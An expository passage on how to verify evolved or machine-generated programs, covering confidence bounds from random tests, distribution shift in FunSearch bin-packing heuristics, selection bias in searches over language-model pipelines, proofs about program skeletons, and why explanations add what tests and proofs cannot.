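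When no one can check a result directly, people usually rely on tests. If *n* randomly chosen cases all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, or about 1% for 300 tests. This bound applies only to cases of the same kind as the tests, so passing them doesn't show how well the program handles other kinds. In the MEoH experiments, for example, a heuristic from FunSearch used an average of 2.2% more bins than the theoretical minimum when the bins had a capacity of 100, but 43.6% more when they had a capacity of 500.

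*Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) raises the general question of how results from a particular set of trials can establish that a system will meet a standard in all cases. The results can't establish this without a further reason to believe the untested cases are similar. An explanation of the program could provide that reason.

Tests also become less reliable if people use them to choose the program. Gideoni and colleagues examined searches for programs that organise several calls to a language model to solve competition mathematics problems. The searches selected programs after only three noisy evaluations, which favoured programs that scored well by luck. On new problems, all the selected programs did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. A fair test needs cases that played no part in the search or in choosing between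 its results.

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tested. It may not require reading the evolved part of the program. The skeleton for online bin packing passes the heuristic only bins with enough room for the item, so no bin is ever overfilled, whatever scores the heuristic returns. Proving this takes a few lines of reasoning about the skeleton. Proving that the heuristic will use few bins is much harder, and a proof of one property does not establish the other. If the proven property leaves out something that matters to users, a program can have that property and still be useless to them.

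Checking, testing and proving establish what a program does but do not explain it. Two printer rules may give the same score to every document in an office's records, pass the same tests, and be proved never to crash, even though one estimates printing time from the page count and the other relies on a list of the usual documents. When the office starts printing posters, someone who understands the first rule will know to replace the page count with a better estimate of printing time, which they could not learn from the test results alone.
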